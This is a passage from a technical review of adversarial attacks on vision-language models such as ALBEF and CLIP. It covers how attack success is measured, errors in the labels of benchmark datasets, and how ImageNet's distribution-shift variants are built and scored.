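Zheng and colleagues attacked ALBEF on both tasks with full access to its weights. Their own method, Feature Guidance Attack (FGA), targets the final layer, which produces the answer. It pushes the joint embedding away from the direction representing the correct answer and towards the nearest wrong one. The table gives ALBEF's accuracy after the attacks, and the grounding results use the RefCOCO+ validation images.

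| Attack | Entailment accuracy (%) | Grounding accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 58.4 |
| Text only | 55.1 | 49.2 |
| Image only | 42.7 | 45.8 |
| Both, computed separately | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Co-Attack | 19.4 | 36.6 |
| FGA, image only | 5.7 | 36.5 |
| FGA with text attack | 2.8 | 34.1 |

The attack lowers ALBEF's accuracy much more on entailment than on grounding. Entailment accuracy falls to 2.8%, far below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three equally common labels, so the attacker is steering ALBEF to wrong answers. In grounding, ALBEF still picks the right box for 34.1% of phrases, more than half its accuracy before the attack. It can only choose among the detector's boxes, so a photograph with few boxes offers few wrong answers. The result may also depend on how well the attack's objective suits this kind of output, so 34.1%, like any score under attack, is an upper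 bound on accuracy under stronger attacks.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacking both the image and the text is consistently stronger than attacking one. But FGA, which perturbs only the image, lowers entailment accuracy by almost 14 points more than Co-Attack does. Adding a word change to FGA lowers it by only another 2.9 points. Co-Attack therefore outperformed the simpler image attack partly because that image attack was weak.

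Zhang and colleagues' own results support this. They based their conclusion on attacks that move embeddings. On ALBEF, the strongest of these succeeded on 42.3% of entailment pairs when changing only the image and 52.7% when changing both inputs. When they targeted the model's final answer, an image-only attack reached 77.3% and Co-Attack, which coordinates changes to both inputs, reached 79.3%. Changing both inputs without coordination reached 70.6%, less than changing the image alone. On TCL, the three rates were 72.5%, 76.4% and 66.5%. A tester who attacks only embeddings may therefore attribute damage to the changed word that a better image attack would have caused alone.

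Attack success rates for grounding have the same denominator problem as those for retrieval. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 19.2% for their strongest embedding attack on the validation images, where ALBEF's clean accuracy is about 58.4%. The attack lowers accuracy to about 39% if the rate is a share of all phrases, or to about 47% if it is a share of the phrases ALBEF grounded correctly before the attack.

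Attacks can also transfer between tasks. Lu and colleagues computed image perturbations for retrieval on ALBEF, then used the perturbed images to test the same model on grounding. SGA's images lowered validation accuracy from 58.5% to 53.6%, and Co-Attack's lowered it to 54.3%. In a similar test by He and colleagues, SA-Attack lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 56.2%. SA-Attack is stronger than SGA in most of their retrieval transfers, so how well an attack transfers between models in one task doesn't predict how well it transfers to another task. Both papers tested ALBEF, but their clean accuracies differ by 1.6 points, more than twice the drop that SA-Attack caused.

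### Later attacks and changes of budget

SGA's successors mostly add variety to the images and sentences used in computing the attack, since a perturbation that works on many versions of an input should depend less on the details of one model. SA-Attack varies captions by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing words, and it cuts images into blocks and transforms each block differently. Its attacks computed on ALBEF succeeded against TCL 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.1% for SGA. From CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, the success rate rose from 39.6% to 45.7%. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, the gain was 2.5 points, or 20 of 815 images.

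Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, measured what SGA's resizing contributes when ALBEF is the source. It improved transfer by 6 to 18 points, but success on the target models remained considerably lower than on ALBEF. They attribute this to overfitting: SGA varies only the current attacked image, so the perturbation adapts to the source model. Their method draws its variations from a triangle whose corners are the original image, the previous attacked image and the current one. If $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are non-negative weights that sum to 1, each sample is

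$$x_{\text{sample}} = \lambda_1 x + \lambda_2 x'_{k-1} + \lambda_3 x'_k$$

Samples near the original and previous images worked best. The method also projects image embeddings onto the subspace spanned by a set of text descriptions, which discards image features that have no counterpart in language. Two models trained on similar captions should differ less in how they represent the remaining features.

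The Co-Attack, SGA and SA-Attack papers all state a budget of 2/255, ten steps and one replaced word. This makes them easier to compare than the classification papers, but their results give little evidence about larger budgets such as 4/255.

As printed, the procedure in the SA-Attack paper could exceed its stated budget of 2/255. It starts from random noise of up to 0.05 (nearly 13/255), then limits each step to within 2/255 of the current attacked image instead of the original, which would allow a far larger total change. This may be a misprint, since the perturbation stays within the budget according to the text, but anyone comparing SA-Attack with SGA should check the largest pixel change in the images themselves.

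A one-word budget also allows a stronger attack on a short phrase than on a long caption. Changing one word affects a twelfth of a twelve-word caption but a third of a RefCOCO+ phrase such as "woman in red", and that word may be the only one that identifies her. Success rates for text attacks on captions and on short phrases are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same nominal budget.

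### Four datasets, two sets of photographs

Zhang and colleagues found that attacking both inputs through the embeddings worked better than attacking one in retrieval, entailment and grounding, on all four datasets. These datasets draw on only two collections of photographs, because SNLI-VE takes its images from Flickr30K and RefCOCO+ takes its images from MSCOCO. Any peculiarity of those photographs can therefore affect two tasks at once. SNLI-VE also shares some of its language with Flickr30K, because its sentences were first written in response to Flickr30K captions. This overlap weakens the agreement across tasks that papers often present as a sign that a finding is general.

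A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each dataset gives an estimate of the same quantity with the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two datasets that share a collection have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average over the four datasets is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{4}$$

which is what $4/(1+\rho)$ independent datasets would give. With no correlation, there are four independent tests. With $\rho = 0.5$ there are about 2.7, and with $\rho = 1$ there are two. The true correlation is unknown and is probably well below 1, because the tasks ask for different outputs and their test images need not be the same ones.

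The models also overlap, since ALBEF appears in all three tasks and TCL has the same architecture. When grounding and retrieval results for ALBEF agree, this may reflect its image encoder as much as anything general about vision-language models. A stronger test of claims about joint attacks would use photographs from another source and a model with a different encoder, and would report image-only rates next to the combined ones.

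## Audits of the labels

Every score so far depends on the labels in the test sets. When a label is wrong, the benchmark can count a correct answer as a mistake, or count an attack as successful when it did no harm. Several groups have rechecked the labels against the images.

### Why a photograph breaks the "neutral" label

The errors in SNLI-VE, the entailment dataset, come from replacing each caption with its photograph while keeping the labels. The "entailment" and "contradiction" labels remain correct, because if a true caption implies or contradicts a sentence, so does the photograph. But "neutral" only means that the caption does not show whether the sentence is true, and the photograph may show it. *e-ViL* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for models that explain their answers, gives the example of a caption about a man and woman getting married. The sentence to be judged places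 them inside a church, so the label is "neutral". The photograph shows an outdoor wedding, so the correct label is "contradiction".

*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier estimate, from a random sample of 171 neutral test pairs, that about 31% of neutral labels are wrong. The estimate for the other two labels was 1% or less. Do and colleagues checked 150 neutral pairs themselves and found an error rate of 30.6%. They then paid crowdworkers to relabel all the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. Three workers judged each pair, and each had to highlight the deciding words and write an explanation. About 62% of the pairs stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. In a new sample of 150 formerly neutral pairs, Do and colleagues disagreed with 18 of the new labels (12%). They attributed 12 of these disagreements to ambiguity and six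 to workers' errors.

*e-ViL* reports a higher error rate, with 38.6% of the neutral labels wrong in a manually checked sample of 535 pairs. Relabelling changed 39% of the neutral labels in its validation and test sets.

| | 2020 correction | 2021 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Do and colleagues | *e-ViL* |
| Neutral labels judged wrong in a sample | 31% of 171, 30.6% of 150 | 38.6% of 535 |
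| Neutral labels changed by relabelling | about 38% | 39% |
| Error among these pairs afterwards | 12% | – |
| Final test set: entailment / neutral / contradiction | 39 / 20 / 41% | 35 / 26 / 39% |
| Training set labels | unchanged | filtered automatically |

The two corrected datasets are easy to confuse because both papers use the name e-SNLI-VE. Do and colleagues also call their corrected labels SNLI-VE-2.0, and describe the 2021 dataset as an update. The shares of the three labels just after relabelling are almost identical in the two papers, so both may rest on the same crowdworkers' answers, in which case the 38% and 39% are not independent findings. The final test sets differ because *e-ViL* later removed pairs with poor explanations.

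Sampling error could explain part of the gap between 31% and 38.6%, because the margin of error is about seven points for 171 pairs and four for 535. Differences in judgement probably contribute too. When three members of the 2020 team independently labelled 100 random pairs, all three agreed on only 54. They disagreed about emotions read from faces, matters of taste such as whether a sign is ugly, and words like "crowded".

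Neutral pairs make up a third of the original test set. With the 2021 estimate, the share of all test labels that are wrong is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 38.6\% \approx 13\%$$

and with the 2020 estimate it is about 10%. A model that always gave the right answer would therefore score about 87% to 90% on SNLI-VE. Yet Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, cite a score of 91.2% for a model called OFA. If the estimates are right, OFA must reproduce some of the wrong labels. A model can learn to do so because the training set contains the same kind of error. Pitta and colleagues also describe a model that trained on captions alone and did about as well on SNLI-VE as one trained on images, which again suggests that the labels follow the captions.

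*e-ViL* cleaned the training set using the other captions of each photograph. For each image-sentence pair labelled neutral, a language model judged the sentence against all five captions, and the pair was dropped if the combined judgements clearly contradicted the label. On the sample of 535, this lowered the error rate among neutral labels from 39% to 24%.

### Retrieval: correct matches that nobody recorded

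MSCOCO's labels omit many correct matches between captions and images. Each caption is matched only to the image its writer was looking at, but "a man playing tennis" fits many photographs. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, searched for the missing matches. Checking every pair in the test split would have required 125 million judgements, so they used 1,332 captions and 1,261 images as queries and collected the top five results for each query from each of five models, including CLIP. Crowdworkers then judged 43,200 of these pairs, in batches that each included one known match and one known mismatch as a check.

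After adding matches from an earlier audit, Chun and colleagues had 11,279 matching images for the 1,332 captions, 8.47 times as many as MSCOCO records. For the 1,261 images they had 22,550 matching captions, 3.58 times as many. The matches that MSCOCO does record are nearly all correct, but because so many others are missing, a model that ranks something else first may also be right.

CLIP ViT-B/16, the encoder in many of the retrieval attacks, has a Recall@1 of 42.7% with MSCOCO's labels and 71.1% with the extended ones, averaged over both search directions. The second figure covers only the sampled queries, but if they are typical, about half of the searches scored as failures with MSCOCO's labels returned a correct result. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked matches that none of the five models proposed, or lower, because Chun and colleagues counted "partially yes"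 answers as matches.

With several correct results per query, the whole top of the ranking can be scored. For a query with $R$ matches, Chun and colleagues use

$$\text{mAP@}R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,\text{rel}(i)$$

where $\text{rel}(i)$ is 1 if result $i$ is a match and 0 otherwise, and $P(i)$ is the share of matches among the first $i$ results. Suppose $R$ is 8. A list with only its first result wrong scores 66.0%, and a list with only its first result right scores 12.5%. Recall@1 gives them 0% and 100%. People in the study strongly preferred the first list.

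The new measure changed how 25 models ranked on unattacked data. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between mAP@R and Recall@1 on 1,000-image subsets of MSCOCO was 0.47, so roughly a quarter of model pairs swapped places. Some of that comes from the change of measure, since Recall@1 on the extended labels had a correlation of 0.72 with the original Recall@1. The extended set may also favour models that resemble the five that proposed the matches, though Chun and colleagues chose those five to be diverse for this reason.

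### Grounding: many errors are harmless

In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) manually checked the validation and test sets of RefCOCO+ and two related datasets, RefCOCO (which allows location words) and RefCOCOg (which has longer phrases). They counted errors such as typos, phrases that don't fit the marked object, and inaccurate boxes before building their own benchmark, Ref-L4.

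RefCOCO+, the dataset that attack papers use, came out worst. Chen and colleagues found errors in 5,201 of its 21,373 phrases (24%), compared with 3,054 of 21,586 in RefCOCO (14%) and 675 of 14,498 in RefCOCOg (5%). But removing the faulty items raised models' accuracy by only 1.6 to 3.1 points across the three datasets. On RefCOCO+, a model called CogVLM-Grounding went from 88.55% to 91.43%. Its accuracy $a$ on the removed items follows from the two scores:

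$$88.55 = 0.757 \times 91.43 + 0.243\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 80\%$$

The model therefore chose the recorded box for about four-fifths of the items that Chen and colleagues rejected. Many of the labelling errors must be mild, such as a misspelt word or a slightly loose box, so the 24% overstates the share of answers that are marked wrongly on RefCOCO+. A typo could still matter in an adversarial test if it lowers the model's confidence in its answer and makes that answer easier for an attack to change.

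### ImageNet's single labels

ImageNet's labels have been audited more often than those of the other datasets here. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many of the errors to the question the original annotators were asked. They saw an image with one proposed label and had to say whether the label was valid, ignoring any other objects. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it could therefore enter the dataset as either class.

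In the most recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set in repeated rounds, with people and language models checking the labels together. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained no object from any ImageNet class.

Earlier estimates vary. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites one audit of 20,000 images in which roughly 20% had several valid labels, and another, of a subset, in which 40–60% did. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20% for wrong labels. Some of this variation must come from the definitions, since auditors have to decide whether to label background objects and how to separate similar classes.

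Volkov and colleagues also found that the corrections raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet's labels and by 5–6% for large multimodal models. The gain was probably smaller for the first group because training on ImageNet teaches a model the annotators' habits as well as the classes. The label errors carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet, so they affect measurements of robustness to distribution shift as well as to attacks.

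### When wrong labels cancel out

Let $\eta$ be the share of test labels that are wrong. Let $C$ and $R$ be the model's clean and robust accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and let $m_C$ and $m_R$ be the shares of mislabelled images on which its answer matches the wrong label before and after the attack. The measured scores are

$$\hat C = (1-\eta)\,C + \eta\, m_C \qquad \hat R = (1-\eta)\,R + \eta\, m_R$$

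If the model never reproduces a wrong label, $m_C$ and $m_R$ are zero and both scores shrink by the same factor. With 13% wrong labels, a clean accuracy of 80% becomes 69.6% and a robust accuracy of 40% becomes 34.8%. The attack success rate among images that were correct before the attack is 50% with or without the wrong labels, because the mislabelled images are in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

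If a tester counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success, the errors do not cancel, and the success rate would be 65.2% instead of 60%. The extra 5.2 points come from images with wrong labels, which the model answered correctly both before and after the attack.

Label errors are less of a problem when comparing two attacks on the same model, because both are scored against the same labels. Even if many labels are wrong, a large gap between the attacks will usually remain.

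A clean score can also stay nearly the same when many labels change, so a stable score is poor evidence that label errors don't matter. Do and colleagues tested one model on the original and corrected entailment labels. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the three classes, was 73.0% on the original labels and 73.2% on the corrected ones.

### When they inflate an attack's success

Wrong labels inflate the success rate when the model has learned to reproduce them. In the wedding example, a model trained on SNLI-VE may answer "neutral", matching the label. If an attack changes the answer to "contradiction", the attack counts as a success even though the new answer is correct. If the model in the calculation above reproduces 60% of the wrong labels before the attack and none afterwards, measured clean accuracy is 77.4%, measured robust accuracy is still 34.8%, and the success rate rises from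 50% to 55%.

Images with several valid labels cause the same problem without any label being wrong. Suppose that CLIP gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "desk", 0.4 for "desktop computer" and 0.1 for "printer", and that the photograph shows a desk and a computer but no printer. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, "desk" leads "desktop computer" by 0.002 in cosine similarity and "printer" by 0.016. An attacker needs about seven times as large a change to produce the wrong answer "printer" as to produce "desktop computer", which is a correct description of the photograph. Attacks with small budgets are the most likely to stop at such an alternative. A fairer test would use the full set $S$ of valid labels. The attack would raise

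$$-\log \sum_{k \in S} p_k(x+\delta)$$

and would succeed only if the model's answer fell outside $S$.

In retrieval, an attack counts as successful if it pushes the recorded match below another image. If that image is one of the seven or so unrecorded images that also fit the caption, a person searching would notice nothing wrong. This probably inflates the success rates of weak transfer attacks more than those of strong white-box attacks, because a weak attack leaves most of the ranking intact. The effect should also be smaller on Flickr30K, because its test split is smaller. To measure it, testers would have to use the extended labels to score the rankings after an attack.

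### When they reverse a ranking

For two defences A and B on the same test set, the measured difference in robust accuracy is

$$\hat R_A - \hat R_B = (1-\eta)(R_A - R_B) + \eta\,(m_A - m_B)$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the shares of wrong labels that each defence reproduces under attack. If the shares are equal, label errors shrink the gap but keep the order. Now suppose that 12% of labels are wrong, A is truly one point better, and B reproduces wrong labels ten percentage points more often. The first term is 0.88 points and the second is −1.2, so B appears to lead by 0.3 points.

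Such a difference is plausible on ImageNet because TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels and FARE uses no labels, so TeCoA has more opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. The audit by Volkov and colleagues covered only clean accuracy, so it is unknown whether the same advantage holds under attack. But relabelling changed the gap between two kinds of model by about four points, and many of the fine-tuning methods compared earlier differ by less than two. Testing more images would not reduce this error, because it is systematic.

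### Partial remedies, and who uses them

Some common choices in attack papers reduce label noise, whether or not the researchers made them for that reason. In entailment, Zhang and colleagues avoided the faulty neutral labels by attacking only pairs labelled "entailment", where the error rate is 1% or less. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023; accepted for publication in January 2025) does the same.

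Another choice is to measure attack success only on inputs that the model got right before the attack, as *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) does for retrieval. This excludes cases where the model is right and the label is wrong, but keeps cases where the model has learned the wrong label. Many papers also report Recall@5 and Recall@10, which can still count a retrieval as correct when an unrecorded match ranks first. But even ten results can be too few, because an MSCOCO image has 17.9 matching captions on average in the extended set.

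Attack papers have been slow to adopt the corrected datasets. Fang and colleagues cite the 2020 entailment audit but name SNLI-VE and RefCOCO+ as their test sets, and the paper accepted in January 2025 uses the original MSCOCO, Flickr30K and SNLI-VE. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* still reported success rates at Recall@1 on MSCOCO, ranging from 67% to 96% on models other than the one used to compute the attack. In some of those successes, the top-ranked result may have been another correct match.

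Researchers who study visual entailment without adversarial attacks switched to corrected labels sooner. Pitta and colleagues tested a Llama model on e-SNLI-VE because of the errors in SNLI-VE's neutral labels. In one table they cite the 2020 paper as the source of the dataset, but the counts are from the 2021 version.

Switching to ECCV Caption for retrieval would take little work because it uses MSCOCO's images and captions. Anyone who has saved the rankings from an attack can rescore the sampled queries without running the attack again.

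## The ImageNet variants and how each was built

The most common tests of distribution shift are also based on ImageNet. Several groups have built test sets that keep ImageNet's class names but change the images, so anyone can run a model on both without retraining it. Six of these sets recur in papers on vision-language models.

| Dataset | Images | ImageNet classes covered | Source of the images | Intended difference from ImageNet |
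|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr, by ImageNet's own procedure | None |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white drawings | No colour, little texture |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, embroidery, toys and the like | Style and material |
| ObjectNet | about 50,000 | 113 (of its 313) | Photographs by crowdworkers | Background, rotation, viewpoint |
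| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million | 1,000 | ImageNet's validation images | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage |

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images, for a total of 3.75 million images.

### What each dataset changes

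Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to test whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated scores. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, had crowdworkers screen them using the original instructions, and drew 10,000 images from those that passed. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

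Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. This suggests that tuning to the test set did not cause the drop. Developers of newer models had more chances to tune to it, so those models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. A detail of how people select images can therefore change accuracy by more than ten points, even when everyone tries to follow the same procedure.

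The other datasets differ from ImageNet on purpose. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to test whether networks recognise objects by their overall shape. They point out that people photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a network can tell the two apart without looking at the animal. A drawing keeps the outline and removes most of the other clues. Their AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored 12.0% on it. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) passed the training photographs through random filters, which disturb texture more than shape. It reports that AlexNet's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 18.1%, which suggests that texture is part of the difficulty.

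ImageNet-R covers many styles and materials, so its images have colour and texture, but these often differ from the real object's. ObjectNet consists of ordinary photographs of objects in unusual positions. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet's makers controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint, which photographers otherwise choose in similar ways for each kind of object.

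ImageNet-C consists of existing ImageNet photographs altered with 15 types of corruption. *RobustART* (2021) sorts these into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each altered image has the same label as its original, so testers can see how a corruption affects a model's results on individual photographs. Unlike adversarial attacks, the corruptions are the same for every model. Researchers have since built test sets intended to replace ImageNet-C for models trained on web data.

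### Why ImageNet-A is hard

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A by downloading many photographs for each class and using ResNet-50 classifiers to filter them. The filter removed photographs that the classifiers got right and any for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability above 15%. People then removed unclear images and images with several objects.

This kind of filter makes the dataset hardest for the network used to filter it. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 24 of 100 photographs, and 16 of these are the same for both. If the dataset keeps only the 24 that A misclassifies, A scores 0% and B scores 33%, because B classifies 8 of them correctly. If B is used as the filter instead, the scores are reversed. The two networks are equally accurate on the full set, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from the selection.

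Real scores show the same dependence. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with standard classifiers that have the same architecture but were trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Image encoder | Training | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 62.7 | 22.2 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
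| | CLIP | 59.9 | 52.6 | 35.5 | 22.8 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Standard | 76.2 | 64.3 | 25.2 | 2.7 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| | CLIP | 62.3 | 56.1 | 41.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Standard | 78.7 | 71.2 | 32.6 | 33.6 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| | CLIP | 63.4 | 55.7 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 69.3 | 43.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 84.2 | 74.1 | 38.1 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| | CLIP | 66.9 | 62.5 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 77.8 | 53.5 |

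On ImageNet-A, CLIP leads the standard model by 22 to 27 points when both are ResNets but trails slightly when both are vision transformers. Much of its lead over the ResNets may come from making different mistakes than they do. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP leads with every architecture. The standard transformers may have had an extra advantage, since 84.2% is high for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone.

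### Scores over 200 classes and over 1,000

CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 77.8% on ImageNet-R and 66.9% on ImageNet, but testers normally give it only the 200 class names that ImageNet-R covers, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet. The higher score therefore doesn't show that paintings and toys are easier for it to classify than photographs.

Shortening the list of candidate classes can raise accuracy but not lower it, as long as the list still includes the correct class. If the correct class has the highest similarity among 1,000 candidates, it also has the highest among any 200 that include it. Suppose the two highest cosine similarities for an image of an embroidered fox are 0.24 with the prompt for "quilt" and 0.23 with the prompt for "fox". The model predicts "quilt" over all 1,000 classes, but it predicts "fox" if the 200 include "fox" and not "quilt".

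A crude model shows how large the effect could be. If every wrong class independently had the same small chance $q$ of beating the correct one, the accuracy over $K$ classes would be $(1-q)^{K-1}$. An accuracy of 60% over 1,000 classes would then correspond to

$$0.6^{199/999} \approx 90\%$$

over 200. Real mistakes cluster among similar classes, so the actual increase depends on whether the list of 200 keeps the closest rivals. A fair comparison therefore uses the model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes, with the same 200 names on offer.

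The length of the class list may also explain why two papers report different ObjectNet results for CLIP ViT-B/32. Wang and colleagues report 43.6%, while Xing and colleagues report 33.3%. On ImageNet and three of its variants, the papers differ by only two to four points, which could be because Wang and colleagues used 80 prompts per class and Xing and colleagues used one. The ten-point gap on ObjectNet would make sense if one test used the 113 shared classes and the other used all 313.

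### Effective robustness

Comparing raw accuracy on a shifted test set has another problem. Models that do well on ImageNet usually do well on its variants too, so a high score may say nothing about the shift itself. Rohan Taori and co-authors addressed this in a 2020 study of ImageNet models. They fitted a trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a shifted set, and asked how far above that trend a model lies. For a model $m$, the effective robustness is

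$$\rho(m) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(m) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(m)\big)$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the shifted set that the trend predicts. They also defined relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted set when a technique turns a model $m$ into $m'$:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(m') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(m)$$

Most of the techniques they tested gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, where the images are unmodified. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Wang and colleagues reuse 194 models from that study as a reference: 78 standard ones, 86 built to be robust and 30 trained on extra data.

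For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues published the line that fits their models, in percent:

$$\beta(a) = 1.11\,a - 20.2$$

CLIP ViT-B/16 has 66.9% accuracy on ImageNet, so the line predicts $1.11 \times 66.9 - 20.2 \approx 54.1\%$ on ImageNet-V2. Its actual accuracy is 62.5%, which gives an effective robustness of 8.4 points. The standard ViT-B/16 has 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is 73.3% and its actual accuracy is 74.1%, so its effective robustness is only 0.9 points. The standard model is still the better choice for classifying ImageNet-V2 because its accuracy there is more than 11 points higher. Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy is above the trend, so it can be high even for a model with poor accuracy on both datasets.

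By the same calculation, all six CLIP encoders in that paper are 5.6 to 8.4 points above the line. The four standard models range from 1.6 points below it to 4.0 points above it, so a gap of one or two points between models means little.

Effective robustness does not work as a measure on ImageNet-A because the filter removed the regular relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy that it relies on. From the standard ResNet-101 to the standard ViT-B/32, accuracy rises by 2.5 points on ImageNet and by 31 points on ImageNet-A. No straight line fits both these models and the weaker ones, which all score near zero on ImageNet-A.

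### The gap that CLIP closed

In 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, claimed that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the robustness gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under natural shifts. It compared CLIP with a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy. This match matters because the gap also shrinks if a model gets worse on ImageNet.

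The 2024 benchmark covers seven natural shifts: the five in the table above and two sets of video frames. The standard ViT-B/16 averages 58.8% on them, 25.4 points below its ImageNet accuracy. CLIP ViT-B/16 averages 62.3%, only 4.7 points below its own. CLIP's gap is 82% smaller, but 17.3 of the 20.8 points of reduction come from its lower accuracy on ImageNet and only 3.5 from its higher accuracy on the shifted images. With ResNet-101, the gap is 75% smaller, and each source accounts for about half of the reduction. These calculations are rough because they use ImageNet accuracy over all 1,000 classes.

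CLIP's improvement also varies greatly between datasets. With ViT-B/16, it scores 27 points higher than the standard model on ImageNet-R, 10 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 2 higher on ObjectNet, but 12 lower on ImageNet-V2. It gains most on art and drawings, which are common on the web. Separate experiments test whether CLIP had already seen such images in training.

The advantage does not carry over to synthetic shifts, where testers alter existing images. Across ImageNet-C, two similar datasets and a range of attacks, Wang and colleagues found CLIP 11.8% less accurate on average than the standard models. However, these CLIP models start about 16 points lower on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues note that effective robustness is comparable on these tests. The results therefore show no special robustness to corruption, but they are weak evidence that CLIP is unusually fragile. CLIP does have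 a weakness of its own, because it learned from images that contain writing, and printing a wrong class name on a photograph can change its answer. Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 34.7% from such attacks.

### Tuning on ImageNet, testing on four variants

Later work mostly tests whether a method can improve CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift. Papers usually report accuracy on ImageNet and the unweighted average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. These comparisons include two kinds of methods, which use different information.

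Prompt learning methods such as CoOp and MaPLe train on labelled ImageNet images, then keep their learned parameters fixed. CoOp tunes only the prompt, while MaPLe also adds learned vectors inside both encoders. Neither method uses the variants before testing, so the evaluation counts as domain generalisation, although CLIP's original training data may have included similar images.

Test-time adaptation methods learn from the unlabelled test images. TPT adjusts the prompt to make predictions on altered copies of each image more certain, as the defence R-TPT does, but TPT uses only the copies on which CLIP is most confident. TDA avoids retuning the prompt by storing the embeddings of confidently classified test images in a cache for each class and comparing later images with them. By the definitions in the 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, such methods have access to the target domain as a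 stream of data, which domain generalisation does not allow.

*Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds using CLIP ViT-B/16. Its own method, MCP++, has one cache for confident examples, one for examples close to the centre of their class, and one for uncertain examples that count against a class.

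| Method | Learns from | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 66.7 | 60.9 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 57.2 |
| CoOp | Labelled ImageNet | 71.5 | 64.2 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 59.3 |
| MaPLe | Labelled ImageNet | 70.7 | 64.1 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 77.0 | 60.3 |
| TPT | Each test image | 69.0 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 77.1 | 60.8 |
| TDA | Stream of test images | 69.5 | 64.7 | 50.5 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 63.9 |
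| DPE | Stream of test images | 71.9 | 65.4 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 64.4 |
| MCP++ | Stream of test images | 72.6 | 65.8 | 54.4 | 59.8 | 81.7 | 65.4 |

The paper prints 60.7 as MaPLe's average, but its four scores average 60.3.

### Which variants supply the gain

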